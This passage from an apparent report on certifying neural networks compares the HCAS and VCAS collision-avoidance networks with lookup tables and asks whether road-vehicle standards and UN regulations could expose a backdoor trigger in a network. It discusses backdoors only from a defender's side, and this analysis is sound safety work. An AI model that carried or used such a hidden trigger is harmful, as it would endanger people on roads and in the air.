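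The final HCAS networks gave the right answer at 99.65% of the grid points. The networks and their corrections together take up 4.76 mebibytes, while a table-only version of the collision-avoidance system would need at least 4 gibibytes. For VCAS, a related prototype that advises pilots to climb or descend, the networks were right at 97.77% of points. VCAS has far more points, so its corrections take up 221 of the system's 223 mebibytes.

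Christensen and colleagues used the same data for training, validation and testing, which would normally break the rule on independent test data. They argue that the rule serves no purpose here because the data contains every input the network will receive. In service, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before consulting the table or the network.

This rounding would also defeat a trigger like the one in Case B. An attacker could send any pattern of bits, but the network would receive only the nearest of a limited number of grid points, and engineers have checked the network's answer at each one. The protection lasts only while the installed weights are the ones they checked.

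Rounding to the values in the table reduces precision. HCAS has 41 values for bearing over a full circle, or about one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the apparent position of an aircraft 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet. Near the boundary between "left" and "right", that could change the advice. A full-scale system would also need a much larger table. Each part of ACAS Xu, the drone version, has about 1.2 billion encounters, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified product. Engineers could not apply the method to a camera-based controller, because it has no such table.

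### Rules for road vehicles

Carmakers use several overlapping standards, most of them voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Document | What it covers | Could it expose a trigger like the one in Case B? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | No; its code-coverage measures reveal little about a network |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough | Only by luck; it does not cover attacks |
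| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses in AI components | Possibly, if checks on the data find tampered examples |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | Only if the developer or assessor chooses a method that can find it |
| UN Regulation 157 | Approval of automated lane keeping | No; its tests use realistic traffic situations |

ISO 26262 applies most easily to conventional faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A network that misreads an unusual scene may have no such fault. Carmakers therefore also use ISO 21448, which classifies driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and driving, until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits Case A but not Case B, because the remaining risk depends on how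 often situations arise naturally.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Under this guidance, developers set safety requirements for the component, manage its data, and build an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a similar argument about the whole vehicle and lists many topics the argument must address. It sets no pass mark for road tests and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. Bezzecchi and colleagues name UL 4600 among the documents that influenced ED-324.

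Independent checking varies by standard and country. For the most critical systems, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the managers responsible for releasing the product, but the assessor can work for the same company. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. In countries that follow the UN rules, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, and the authority or a technical service it appoints examines the safety documents and runs tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigates defects afterwards and can order recalls.

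UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves in some conditions. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at up to 60 kilometres per hour and later at up to 130. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a requirement that does not cover failures nobody could foresee. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and reporting of incidents in service. The final vote is scheduled for June. UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027.

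Two other UN regulations deal with deliberate tampering. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and Regulation 156 requires them to protect software updates. These rules can make it harder for an attacker to alter a network's weights or send false data to its sensors, but they do not require anyone to examine a finished network for a backdoor. A backdoor already present in a supplier's network could therefore go unnoticed until someone triggered it on the road.
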